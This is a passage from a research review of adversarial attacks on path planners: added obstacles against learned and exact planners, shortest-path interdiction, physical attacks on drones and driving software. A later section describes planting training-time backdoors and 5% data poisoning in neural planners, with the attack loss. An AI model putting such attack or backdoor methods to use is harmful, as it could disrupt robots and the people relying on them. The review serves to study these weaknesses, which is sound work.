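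That study uses the gradient to suggest a change but keeps the change only if the network does worse. When the researchers removed this check, the attack failed on 9 to 29 more images in every hundred. A simplified model shows why the check matters. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs at least 10 useful ones among them. If the gradient contains no information, an attacker who swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only the helpful swaps needs about 300 steps, whereas one who accepts every new set of pixels succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps.

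The 2017 attack on VINs blocks the highest-ranked cells all at once. Adding obstacles one by one and keeping only those that make the planner do worse would probably be a stronger attack.

### Few enough to try them all

A 28 by 28 map has 784 cells, so there are at most 784 ways to add one obstacle. The number of pairs is

$$\binom{784}{2} = \frac{784 \times 783}{2} = 306{,}936$$

The true numbers are lower because some cells are already blocked and the start and goal must stay free. If a fifth of the cells are blocked, about 625 single insertions and 195,000 pairs remain.

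The table compares these upper limits with the number of ways to change one pixel in a small colour image. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each run of the network takes a hundredth of a second.

| Change | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One cell on a 28 by 28 map | 784 | 8 seconds |
| Two cells | 306,936 | 51 minutes |
| Three cells | about 80 million | 9 days |
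| One pixel in a 32 by 32 colour image | about 17 billion | over 5 years |

The image has only 1,024 pixels, but each can take any of almost 17 million colours. Su and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary search, which starts with 400 candidate pixels and repeatedly combines them into new ones. One attack could take about 40,000 runs of the network, far more than it takes to try every cell on the map. Faint noise has even more possibilities. If each of the image's 3,072 colour values can stay the same or move one level up or down, the number of combinations has more than 1,400 digits.

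When an attack on an image fails, a better one might still succeed. With a single added obstacle, a robot's owner can rule this out by trying every cell. If a planner always gives the same answer for the same map and handles all 784 single insertions correctly, no single obstacle can mislead it on that trip. This guarantee covers only one map, start and goal, and it doesn't rule out two obstacles that are harmless separately but harmful together.

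Wang and colleagues ran a VIN about 10,000 times to compare their pairs of maps. The same number of runs would have been enough to test every possible placement of one added obstacle on at least a dozen maps.

### An obstacle can change the right answer

Image attacks keep the changes small partly so that the right answer stays the same. A picture of a panda still shows a panda if the added noise is faint enough. Geisler and colleagues point out that changes to an image can also alter its true label or make the image meaningless, so it matters that the size of the changes is limited.

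On a map, the number of cells changed is a poor guide to how the change affects the correct answer. Blocking either (5,3) or (4,4) on the two-gap map changes one cell, but only blocking (4,4) raises the reference cost, from 4 to 10. To expose a planner fault, an attacker has to check the new correct answer with an exact planner or, if the added obstacle is off the old path, rely on that path still being open.

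Go is a close parallel because each point on the board is either empty or occupied, so every change is visible. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from real games. A stone counted as meaningless if a strong version of the program KataGo estimated that it changed the chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. The researchers then looked for positions where the stones led a program to make a losing move.

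With two extra stones, the attack usually succeeded on more than 90% of games when the programs relied on their neural networks alone. Looking ahead lowered the success rate, but the attack still worked on at least 58% of 19 games when KataGo simulated 50 continuations before each move. This suggests that a limited search does not always correct a network's errors.

However, the extra stones also changed the record of recent moves. Lan and colleagues found that the programs depended too heavily on the last move, so some of the mistakes may be due to the order of the moves rather than the position of the stones. A grid map has no move history. Mistakes on it can also be identified more reliably, because an exact planner calculates the right answer, while KataGo only estimates it.

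The fake ball in Pong did not change the agent's best move, because the game continued with the real ball. An obstacle that Szvoren and colleagues added to a robot's cost map was also fake and existed only in software. A detour around it is correct for the map but unnecessary in the room, so the error is in the map, not the planner. If someone puts a real box in the same place, the detour is correct for both the map and the room.

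### One change for a whole trip

An image classifier's label is usually either right or wrong, while a planner's path can be one move too long, ten times too long, or fail to reach the goal at all. This difference depends on whether the system gives a single answer or makes a series of moves, since image attacks on game-playing agents also have degrees of success. Huang and colleagues measured theirs by how far the agent's score fell.

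An attacker who adds noise to a game can choose new noise for every screen. An obstacle usually stays where it is, so one change has to work for the whole trip. This restriction matters less against a VIN, because the network calculates its values once and uses them for every move.

An attack on a game can work by changing only a few screens. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) changed a single pixel at a time in six Atari games. In Breakout, this clearly lowered the scores of agents trained with four different algorithms. The DQN agent did badly even when the researchers attacked only about 1% of the screens. A few wrong moves can lose a game, just as one wrong move can send a robot into a loop.

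### "Implicit" and "dominant" examples

Chen and colleagues named the two kinds of attack in 2018. An "implicit" adversarial example adds invisible noise to the whole input, such as an image. A "dominant" adversarial example adds physical obstacles to a map and changes what the robot senses nearby.

They argue that implicit examples, which spread noise across a picture of the map, cannot work against their A3C robot because it senses only its surroundings.

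The conclusion is right for this robot, but its limited view is only part of the reason. A robot with a camera also has a limited view, and noise in the image could still mislead it. The A3C robot is safe from faint noise mainly because its sensors register each direction as either open or closed, so no value can shift by 0.001. A VIN that receives a grid of zeros and ones is safe for the same reason, even though its input covers the whole map.

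The training algorithm does not protect an agent from faint noise. When Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with A3C, the noise lowered the agents' scores because they received pixels as input.

### Obstacles and physical patches

A patch is the physical attack on images that most resembles an obstacle. It is a printed pattern that the attacker puts somewhere in front of the camera. It is visible and confined to one place, and the attacker can choose its colours freely. But a patch works only through the camera. A solid obstacle takes up space, so a laser scanner would detect it too, and a better camera would not remove it.

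In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested patches on simulated robot arms that follow instructions. They placed a 25-centimetre square under an object the robot had to handle. Without a patch, one control system completed 95.5% of its tasks. A random patch reduced this to 62.25% and their best patch reduced it to 32.5%, so more than half of the drop required no careful design. A second system was much less sensitive to the random patch, which lowered its success rate from 99% to 92.25%, while an optimised patch lowered it to 41.75%.

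Experiments with obstacles need the same comparison, which the 2018 attack on A3C lacked, to show how much the attacker's choice of place matters.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe earlier patches as conspicuous. They used an image-generating model to make patches that look like ordinary parts of a scene, and they tested printed patches on a real robot arm. Similarly, an attacker who adds an obstacle wants people to see it and think nothing of it.

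### What does it mean for a map to look normal?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes several limits on what an attacker may do. People can't detect an "indistinguishable" change even when they compare the result with the original. A "content-preserving" change may be obvious, as long as the content stays the same. A "non-suspicious" input only has to look real to a person.

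Faint image noise can meet the first standard, but an added obstacle never can, because anyone who compares the two maps cell by cell will find it. An obstacle placed off the shortest path preserves the content in one sense, since the old route still works. Wang and colleagues seem to mean the third standard when they say that a person would take an altered map for a normal one.

An added obstacle is hard to detect on a random map. Suppose each cell on a 28 by 28 map has a one in five chance of being blocked. Such maps have about 157 blocked cells on average, with a standard deviation of 11. If someone blocks one more free cell at random, its position doesn't reveal the change, and the total rises by only one. If there is an even chance that a map has been altered, an observer who sees only that map could guess correctly about 52% of the time at best. A real attacker does not choose at random,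 so an observer who knew the attack might do slightly better.

No study appears to have tested this by showing people altered grid maps, so the closest evidence comes from other tasks. Lan and colleagues showed three amateur Go players 100 of their altered positions alongside the originals. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and reached the same conclusion about the rest after more thought. This confirms that the content stayed the same, but it doesn't show whether the positions would have looked suspicious without the originals. In *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), ten participants recognised standard attacks on an agent's observations more than 80% of the time, so an attack that fools a machine can be obvious to a person.

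An added obstacle is harder to hide on the plan of a tidy warehouse than on a random map, because the shelves form straight rows and a single blocked cell in the middle of an aisle would stand out. In the building itself, the same obstacle might be a pallet that nobody finds unusual.

Whether an added obstacle stands out also depends on what the observer knows. On the two-gap map, blocking (5,3) leaves a lump beside a straight wall. Blocking (4,4) makes the wall more complete, so that map would probably look more normal to a stranger, even though only that obstacle changes the correct route. Someone who works in the building would notice at once that the usual way through was closed, but might ignore a box at (5,3).

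An added obstacle has to look normal only if the attacker needs to avoid attention. Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal, research on fooling the model may miss the real security problem. For example, someone who only wants to stop a delivery robot, and doesn't mind being noticed, can block every route to its destination.

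## Can an added obstacle also harm a planner that searches exactly?

An added obstacle can harm an exact planner, but only by lengthening the trip, making it impossible, or making the planner's map wrong. A planner such as A* returns a shortest path on whatever map it receives, so it makes no planning errors that an obstacle could expose.

Let $C$ and $C'$ be the reference costs of the original and altered maps, and $L'$ the length of the planner's path on the altered map. The extra length then has two parts:

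$$L' - C = (C' - C) + (L' - C')$$

The extra moves after an obstacle is added consist of the detour it makes necessary and any distance the planner wastes. An exact planner never wastes distance, but it still has to take the detour. If someone blocks (4,4) on the two-gap map, A* needs 10 moves instead of 4, and all six extra moves come from the detour. Blocking (5,3) adds no moves.

### A correct path on a wrong map

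A* guarantees a shortest path only on the map it is given, and that map may not match the robot's surroundings. If the map contains a false obstacle, the robot may take an unnecessary detour. If a real obstacle is missing from the map, the planned path may go straight through it.

*Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) describes how the artist Simon Weckert carried 99 phones along an otherwise empty street. Mapping software registered the phones as a traffic jam and routed people around it. The route search may have worked perfectly, since the error was in the traffic data.

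### One obstacle against A*

Szvoren and colleagues tested how much a single false obstacle in a robot's cost map could delay it. They chose the position by trial:

1. Run A* to find the robot's path.
2. Place an obstacle at each step of that path in turn, and run A* again each time.
3. Keep the position that makes the new path longest.

The obstacle was sized to force a detour without cutting off the goal. On the two-gap map, the method would need four runs of A*, one for the original path and one for each of the three cells between the start and the goal. All three obstacle positions tie at 10 moves.

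In simulation, a wheeled robot started at the centre of a warehouse and drove to 23 goals. The researchers also tested a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in three small layouts. They ran each trip three times with the attack and three times without it, which makes 156 runs, although they report 157.

| Setting | Mean delay | Mean delay as a share of normal time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
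| Simulated warehouse | 17.78 s | 36.01% | 91.3% |
| Tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% | 100% |
| T-shaped wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% | 100% |
| Turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% | 100% |

"Success" seems to mean that the obstacle appeared before the robot had passed that spot, so it is a poor measure of the damage. The attack at the turn succeeded every time but delayed the robot by a quarter of a second, which could easily be due to chance with three runs per condition.

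On the real robot, the delay averaged 32.49% across three layouts, slightly less than in simulation, although Szvoren and colleagues describe the real delays as even more pronounced. Most of that delay came from the tunnel. All three layouts used the same planner, so the differences between them must come mainly from the layout. In the tunnel, the obstacle sent the robot along a completely different route, while at the turn the robot could easily go around it.

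The warehouse results show the same pattern. The method mostly placed obstacles in narrow passages and corners, and delays were large on the side of the warehouse with little room to move. Delays did not grow with the straight-line distance to the goal. Szvoren and colleagues suggest that extra distance may add little difficulty beyond some threshold. A simpler explanation is that the length of a detour depends on the nearest way around the obstacle, not on the remaining distance to the goal.

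### When the obstacle appears

The attacker's calculation takes time because it runs A* once for every step of the path. In these experiments, the robot was already moving during the calculation. In the simulation, the attack failed for two of the 23 goals (8.7%), and Szvoren and colleagues attribute the failures to obstacles that appeared too late or in a poor position.

An obstacle that appears very early also tends to do less harm, because the robot can change course before it has gone far in the wrong direction. Suppose someone blocks (4,5) on the two-gap map before the robot sets off. A* takes the lower gap and arrives in 10 moves. If the obstacle appears when the robot is at (4,4), the robot has made two moves and needs another 10 to go back and around, for a total of 12. If it appears after the robot has passed (4,5), it causes no delay.

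The 12-move trip is longer than the altered map's reference cost of 10, but A* planned correctly both times with the map it had. A fair test for a planner fault therefore has to measure the reference cost from the robot's position when the obstacle appears.

Szvoren and colleagues' method selects the best position for an obstacle only if the obstacle is there from the start. An attacker who also predicted where the robot would be could probably cause longer delays.

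### Some maps have a spare route

One obstacle cannot lengthen a trip if there are two shortest paths that share no cells except the start and the goal. This is common in open space. If the goal is ten columns and five rows away and the robot moves in four directions, there are 3,003 shortest paths, and no single obstacle blocks them all. Two obstacles can block them all by occupying the two cells next to the start that these paths pass through, but this adds only two moves.

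In random 15 by 15 mazes, Vie and colleagues' attack on D\* Lite made the path longer or cut off the goal in 66.9% of cases with a single wall and in 82.7% with up to two. This attacker knew the robot's next step and the distance estimate that guided its search. An attacker who knew neither still succeeded in 60.4% of cases with one wall and 82.8% with two. One would expect this if the harm comes from the maze, since the reference cost does not depend on how the planner searches.

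### Shortest-path interdiction

Mathematicians have long studied the same problem as "shortest-path interdiction". In the version in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002), an attacker with a limited budget destroys or lengthens links in a network, and a traveller then takes the shortest remaining path. The attacker tries to make that path as long as possible.

For an attacker who can block up to $k$ cells on a grid map, the problem is

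$$\max_{|B| \leq k} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(B)} |P|$$

where $B$ is the set of added obstacles, $\mathcal{P}(B)$ is the set of paths from start to goal that avoid them, and $|P|$ is the length of a path. The inner part is the reference cost that A* computes. The attacker's task is to find the obstacles that raise it most.

Most of this research considers attackers who remove links, whereas an obstacle removes a whole cell. One can model an obstacle as a removed link by representing each cell as an entrance and an exit joined by a single link, and allowing the attacker to remove only these links.

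### Why one obstacle is easy to place

An attacker who can add one obstacle only has to consider the cells on the shortest path, but running a new search for each cell repeats a lot of work. *Finding the Most Vital Node of a Shortest Path* (Nardelli, Proietti and Widmayer, 2002) shows how to avoid most of that repetition.

Their method first calculates the shortest distance from the start to every point and from every point to the goal. Removing a point on the path then cuts off a "downstream" region, the points beyond it whose shortest routes from the start passed through it. A new route has to enter this region somewhere, and distances from inside the region to the goal have not changed. The method therefore looks for the entry that minimizes the sum of the distance from the start to the edge of the region, the step across, and the remaining distance to the goal.

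On the two-gap map with (4,4) blocked, the region lies to the right of the wall. The 10-move detour consists of 5 moves from the start to the lower gap at (7,4), 1 move to (7,5), and 4 moves from there to the goal.

For a network with $n$ points and $m$ links, this method finds the worst single removal in $O(m + n \log n)$ time, which is about as fast as a standard shortest-path search. Repeating a full search for each point on the path can take $O(mn + n^2 \log n)$ time. The method assumes that no single removal can disconnect the network. If one can, as on a map with a single doorway, an attacker can stop the robot by blocking the doorway.

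Szvoren and colleagues used the slower approach, and delay made some of their attacks fail. A faster method adapted to obstacles that cover several cells could remove much of that delay.

### Why several obstacles are hard to place

With two obstacles, the best position for one depends on the position of the other. On the two-gap map, the best pair that leaves the goal reachable includes the cells marked X:

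```
     1 2 3 4 5 6 7
 1   . . . # . . .
 2   . . . # . . .
 3   . . . # . . .
 4   . S X . . G .
 5   . X . # . . .
 6   . . . # . . .
 7   . . . . . . .
```

The robot now has to start by moving left, and the trip takes 12 moves. If the attacker instead blocks (4,4) first, a second obstacle either leaves the shortest path at 10 moves or cuts off the goal.

The cell (5,2) is not on the original path, so an attacker who tried only pairs of cells from that path would miss the best pair. Vie and colleagues describe an exhaustive search of this kind, which tries every pair of actions in the initial plan. A reliable search would block each cell of the original path in turn, rerun A*, and then try blocking each cell of the new path.

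The number of searches grows quickly with the number of obstacles. With about 30 cells to try for each obstacle, one obstacle takes 30 searches, two take 900 and five take about 24 million. At a thousand searches per second, five obstacles would take almost seven hours and ten would take about 19,000 years.

Better methods exist, but probably none that is fast in every case. *A More Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges* (Bazgan, Fluschnik and colleagues, 2018) surveys what is known about removing links from an undirected network. For any fixed number of removals, the time needed grows only as a power of the network's size. If the number of removals can grow too, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems that researchers believe have no such method.

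Lengthening the shortest path by at least one unit is easy, but Bazgan and colleagues proved that guaranteeing an increase of two is NP-hard. On a grid with four-direction moves, every detour adds an even number of moves, so the easy case there is an increase of two. They also showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within any fixed factor below 4/3 of the longest possible detour.

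Pan and Schild (2013) proved in *Interdiction Problems on Planar Graphs* that the problem remains hard even on directed networks that can be drawn without crossing links. The links in their networks can differ in length, unlike those in a simple grid. But placing a given number of obstacles on a square grid to make the shortest path as long as possible is also NP-hard. Players of tower-defence games face this problem when they build a maze to slow enemies.

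### Does this difficulty protect robots?

NP-hardness gives a robot's owner little protection on small maps, because it describes how much harder the worst cases get as problems grow. According to Pan and Schild, Israeli and Wood's methods already worked efficiently on networks with up to a few thousand points. A 28 by 28 map has only 784 cells. An attacker also doesn't need the best set of obstacles, since a good one can cause a serious delay.

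Solvers are still improving. Croella, Furini and colleagues (2026), in *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem*, study an attacker who wants to lengthen many trips at once with the same removals, as would happen in a warehouse where many robots use the same aisles. Their problem requires every destination to stay reachable, but it is still NP-hard, even for a single trip.

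Croella and colleagues' method adds a penalty to the length of a removed link instead of deleting it. If the penalty is too small, the calculation may send the traveller along a link that no longer exists. If it is too large, the solver's estimates become so loose that it has to examine far more possibilities. By calculating a separate penalty for each link, they solved 190 of 229 test networks within 30 minutes each, compared with 52 using one penalty for all links. In these tests, the attacker wanted to lengthen the trips between all pairs of points. For single trips on grids, one of Israeli and Wood's methods from 2002 was still the fastest they tested.

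Graded costs can make the attacker's problem easier. Croella and colleagues note that earlier researchers found an efficient solution for attackers who can lengthen links by any amount, rather than only remove them. A robot's cost map also has graded costs, so an attacker who could raise them by small amounts might not face the hard version of the problem.

### Many obstacles in open space

An attacker with many obstacles might spread them out instead of calculating the best position for each. In *Adversarial Obstacle Placement with Spatial Point Processes for Optimal Path Disruption*, Zhou, Ceyhan and Charyyev (2025) compared three kinds of random obstacle pattern on a 101 by 101 grid with eight-direction moves: evenly spaced, clustered, and uniformly random. Each obstacle was a disc 9 units wide, and the outer part of the grid stayed mostly clear so that there was always a way around.

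The traveller in this study had an incomplete map and did not plan exactly. It knew where every obstacle was, but some were harmless decoys, and a sensor gave only a probability that each one was real. The traveller could find out whether an obstacle was real at a fixed cost. It then replanned from its current position, using a rule that does not guarantee the lowest total cost.

Compared with uniformly random placement, strongly regular spacing raised the cost of the trip by up to 40%, while clustering lowered it by up to 25%. Clustered obstacles overlap and leave wide corridors between them. Regular spacing raised the cost most when it discouraged obstacles from being closer than about 6 to 8 units, probably because neighbouring discs then overlapped little and left few gaps. Raising the share of real obstacles from 30% to 70% nearly doubled the cost.

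Zhou and colleagues also tried one example of each pattern on the streets of Auburn, Alabama. The trip was 2,067 metres without obstacles. Including a 150-metre penalty for checking obstacles, it came to the equivalent of 2,236 metres with clusters and 2,480 metres with regular spacing. The route itself was therefore less than 1% longer with clusters and about 13% longer with regular spacing.

These results apply best to open areas where the attacker has many obstacles. On the two-gap map, a single block in the upper gap does more damage than several scattered elsewhere. Regular spacing is also more conspicuous. Zhou and colleagues advise travellers who notice it to assume someone placed the obstacles deliberately and take a wide route around them.

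### The part that only inexact planners suffer

A forced detour or a false map can harm any planner, including one that searches exactly. Learned planners can also take needlessly long paths or fail to arrive when a path exists, even if the obstacle leaves a shortest path open. When a barrier stopped the A3C robot but left a way around, A* would have arrived after the detour the barrier required, so the robot's failure to arrive was a weakness of the learned planner.

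Planners that involve no training can also have this weakness. Vie and colleagues attacked Fast Downward, a conventional general-purpose planner, in a setup that did not guarantee the lowest-cost plan. On one set of data-processing tasks, removing up to six actions lowered plan cost by an average of 7 units, because the planner happened to search parts of the problem that it had wrongly skipped. This cannot happen with an exact planner, since removing options never lowers the cost of the best plan. It could happen with a VIN if an added obstacle made it switch from a poor route to a better one.

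On an ordinary grid map, an added obstacle can make Neural A* return a longer path than necessary, but it will still find a path if one exists because it runs a search.

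## Do newer learned planners and real machines show the same weakness?

Nobody appears to have published a test that adds an obstacle to a grid map, chosen to mislead a neural A*, transformer, diffusion or language-model planner that was trained without tampering. These planners do make mistakes on ordinary or randomly altered maps. Outside grid worlds, researchers have made drone planners, driving software and robot arms fail by adding objects, but the failures often did not come from a learned error.

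### Grid planners since 2021

Later work with deliberately chosen obstacles on grids has mostly targeted planners that involve no training, such as D\* Lite in *Adversarial Plannning* and the replanning traveller in Zhou and colleagues' study. The closest evidence for learned planners comes from random changes to mazes.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two networks that take a picture of a maze and return a picture of the path. Like a VIN, each network repeats the same calculation for many rounds, but these networks can run more rounds on a larger maze. Both had trained on 9 by 9 mazes without loops, where the start had exactly one free neighbour. They solved every test maze of this kind. DT-Net, one of the two, also solved all the larger test mazes, up to 99 by 99, when it ran for 3,000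 rounds.

When the start could have several free neighbours, DT-Net solved only 72% of 9 by 9 mazes, while PI-Net solved 94%. Adding loops to the mazes sharply reduced both networks' accuracy, and extra rounds did not help.

DT-Net seems to have learned something close to dead-end filling, which likely explains its trouble with loops. Dead-end filling repeatedly fills in any cell with only one free neighbour, apart from the start and the goal. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the correct path. Loops have no dead ends, so they stay in the answer. On the two-gap map, the method would fill no cells, because every free cell has at least two free neighbours. DT-Net's output matched dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. The match is not perfect, since true dead-end filling would cope with a start that has several neighbours.

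An attacker who can only add obstacles could not exploit either weakness directly. An added obstacle can remove loops and free neighbouring cells but never create them, so in these respects it makes a maze more like the training mazes. Removing a wall would probably do more damage. In a maze without loops, an obstacle on the path cuts off the goal, so only an obstacle off the path could expose a fault in the planner. Knutson and colleagues did not test off-path obstacles.

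### Transformers, language models and diffusion planners

Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, can also learn to solve mazes. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) compares two ways of training them on mazes of up to 30 by 30 cells. It tests the trained networks on new mazes, but not on altered versions of mazes they had solved.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports failures in more detail. In six runs of 1,000 mazes each, the networks failed 36 times. Three failures were timeouts. In 31 others, the path reached the goal but was too long, usually by only two steps, and only one wrong answer did not reach the goal.

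The runs also failed on the same mazes more often than chance would explain. The 33 wrong answers involved only 20 different mazes, and four of the six runs failed on the same maze. Some mazes therefore seem hard for this kind of network in general. An attacker could train a similar network and look for obstacles that produce such mazes, but nobody has shown that this works.

Researchers have tested language models on grids with random layouts. *GridRoute* (2025) describes each map in words, with the coordinates of randomly placed square obstacles, and asks the model for a route. In *MazeEval* (2025), the model had visited the same cell at least ten times in every failure. A VIN can get stuck in the same way, but unlike the language models, it has no record of its earlier moves. OpenAI's o3 hardly ever hit a wall. Claude Opus 4 backtracked 6.8 times on average in 5 by 5 mazes and 68.6 times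 in 12 by 12 mazes. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

*A 1000× Faster LLM-enhanced Algorithm For Path Planning in Large-scale Grid Maps* (2025) deliberately inserts obstacles to test two planners in which a language model assists A\*. The obstacles were huge, such as three bars that each stretched across more than half the map and forced several detours. With one giant obstacle, the newer planner's paths were at most 9.42% longer than the optimum, while the older planner could not finish on maps 300 or more cells wide. The obstacles were not tailored to a particular planner, so the test mainly measures how well the two methods cope with large and unfamiliar maps.

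Diffusion planners start with random noise and refine it step by step into a path. *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning* (2024) combines two models trained with six obstacles and tests them with seven to eleven. The test environments are randomly generated, so they may not include the arrangements that are hardest for the planner.

### Plans that exploit the planner's own errors

A learned planner can also expose its own weaknesses without an attacker. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies planners that use a world model, a network that predicts what a camera will see after a series of actions. The planner searches many series of actions for one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. If the model wrongly predicts success for some actions, a thorough search is likely to find them.

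One of their tasks, Wall, resembles a simpler version of the two-gap map, with two rooms joined by a door. In each round, the planner samples 300 action sequences and uses the best 30 to guide the next round. After 11 rounds, its plans succeeded on 56% of the problems. After 30 rounds, the model predicted better results, but the plans succeeded on only 39%. In one example, the model predicted that the robot would reach the goal, but the robot ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

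Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. On the Wall task, the bad plans exploited incorrect position labels in the training data. These are the kind of learned errors that matter for adversarial maps, because the planner had already found a good plan. An added obstacle might push a planner towards such an error, but Tian and colleagues did not add any.

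An attacker can also give this kind of planner a false goal without changing the robot's surroundings. In *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), faint noise added to the goal picture reduced success on a block-pushing task from 87.0% to 32.3%, while random noise of the same strength did no harm. With a stronger attack, the block ended up closer to the attacker's target than to the real one in 65% of trials.

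### Backdoors planted during training

Backdoor attacks have the highest success rates against neural path planners. The attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training and later activates it with a trigger. On a map, the trigger can look like a small added obstacle, so the attack is easy to confuse with an adversarial map.

Xiong and Jagannathan (2024), in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, planted backdoors in two kinds of planner. One uses a network to suggest points for a path through open space, and the other is a version of A\* with a learned heuristic. Most of the maps were 64 by 64 pixel images, and the trigger was a small shape such as a square.

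The researchers wrote each hidden behaviour as a formula. For example, "Trap" keeps the robot inside a chosen area between steps 7 and 20, and "Waste Energy" sends it back and forth between two distant places. An attacker who controls the training can then minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}(M, \tau) - \lambda\, \phi\big(f(M')\big)$$

The first term rewards the planner $f$ for copying a good path $\tau$ on an ordinary map $M$. The second rewards it for following the hidden behaviour $\phi$ on $M'$, the same map with the trigger added, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. An attacker who doesn't control the training can instead add bad examples to the training data, and poisoning 5% of the data was enough.

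On new maps with the trigger, the planners followed the hidden behaviour at least 94.44% of the time on average in every setting. Without the trigger, their paths were about 0.5% to 3.2% longer than before the attack, so an owner who tested the planner on ordinary maps would probably not notice the backdoor. Further training on clean examples left 85% to 92% of one type of backdoor working.

These figures don't measure how easily an obstacle can mislead a planner trained without a backdoor. The trigger works on almost any map because the planner has learned to respond to it, whereas the attacks on VINs have to choose a new cell for each map and exploit an error that nobody planted. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, also lists backdoors and adversarial attacks as separate threats to planning.

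Xiong and Jagannathan ran one check on honestly trained planners, using gradients to search for a pattern that would produce the hidden behaviours. They found no clear trigger, which suggests that honest training does not create a single pattern that works on every map. The check does not rule out that a different obstacle could mislead the planner on each map.

The results also show a limit to the protection that search offers. Neural A\* normally finds a path if one exists, but the version in this study stops after a maximum number of steps and returns the path to the last point it reached. A corrupted heuristic can make it use up those steps in the wrong part of the map.

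### Obstacles that make a trajectory hard to calculate

Many drones and other robots need a smooth trajectory, not a list of cells. A trajectory optimiser starts with a rough trajectory and adjusts it repeatedly to reduce a cost:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a)$$

Here $x$ describes the trajectory, $J_d$ penalises unwanted motion such as jerks, and $J_c$ penalises coming too close to obstacles at positions $a$. The weights $w_d$ and $w_c$ set how much each penalty counts. An attacker who moves an obstacle changes $a$, and therefore the problem the optimiser must solve.

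Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, looked for obstacle positions that make the problem badly conditioned. The condition number measures how unevenly the cost curves in different directions:

$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

The two $\lambda$s are the strongest and weakest curvature near the best trajectory. For example, the function $\frac{1}{2}(x^2 + 100y^2)$ has a condition number of 100. A simple optimiser has to take small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep $y$ direction. With a step size of 0.01, it minimises the function in $y$ in one step but reduces $x$ by only 1% per step, so it needs about 460 steps to reduce $x$ to a hundredth of its original value. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a single step of size 1 would reach the minimum.

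In a simple two-dimensional example, Vemprala and Kapoor placed a single obstacle in each grid cell in turn. Some positions made the optimiser fail, and others made it take many more steps.

In the main experiments, the obstacle was another robot that chose a new position at every step. It watched how the target changed direction, then moved to a position likely to make the planner's next calculation harder, without having access to the calculations themselves. The table shows how often the target avoided all collisions on a crowded map, across 100 trials per setting. The cautious settings put more weight on avoiding obstacles.

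| Planner and solver | Settings | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | default | 98% | 10% |
| Loco, BFGS | cautious | 99% | 53% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | default | 84% | 11% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | cautious | 100% | 52% |
| Fast, SLSQP | default | 88% | 16% |
| Fast, SLSQP | cautious | 100% | 44% |

When the other robot moved in a random straight line, the target still reached its goal 90% of the time. The choice of position therefore mattered a great deal. Most of the failures were collisions with fixed obstacles, not with the adversary, so the adversary did more than block the target's path.

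The experiments did not show how much of this damage came from bad conditioning. The condition number sometimes rose to very high values during attacks on the Loco planner, but the adversary could also trap the optimiser in a poor solution from which every small change looked worse. These planners were not trained on data, so their errors came from how they search for a trajectory. The adversary also had an advantage over a stationary obstacle because it could respond to every move.

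### Objects that block a motion or stay out of sight

Fixed objects can make robot planners fail too. *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024; listed in Civic and Responsible AI's *RAI and Robotics*) describes two attacks in its abstract. A "planner failure" attack changes the surroundings so that the planner finds no solution. A "blindspot" attack puts part of the scene where the robot's sensors can't detect it, so the planner returns a path that appears safe but leads to a collision.

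On problems from an existing benchmark tool, the planners failed 95% of the time under the first attack and collided 90% of the time under the second. The abstract calls the necessary changes subtle but gives no failure rates for the unaltered scenes.

A blindspot collision need not involve any error in planning, because the planner's map is missing a real obstacle.

### Roadside boxes that stop a car

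Driving software can fail because its rules are too cautious. For *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) built PlanFuzz, a tool that looks for harmless objects that make a car stop or give up a manoeuvre. They tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. The planners followed hand-written rules, not learned ones.

A car should stop when an object blocks the road, so blocking the road would not reveal a weakness in its planner. Wan and colleagues therefore defined "planning invariants", conditions under which an added object should not change the car's decision. For example, a box completely off the road should not make the car stop in its lane. These invariants use the same idea as an off-path insertion, but they rely on driving rules instead of a proof about path lengths.

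PlanFuzz tries different positions for the objects, measures how close each one brings the software to a wrong decision, and concentrates on the positions that bring it closest. The researchers found nine previously unknown flaws and confirmed by hand that none was a false alarm. Eight of the flaws could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop.

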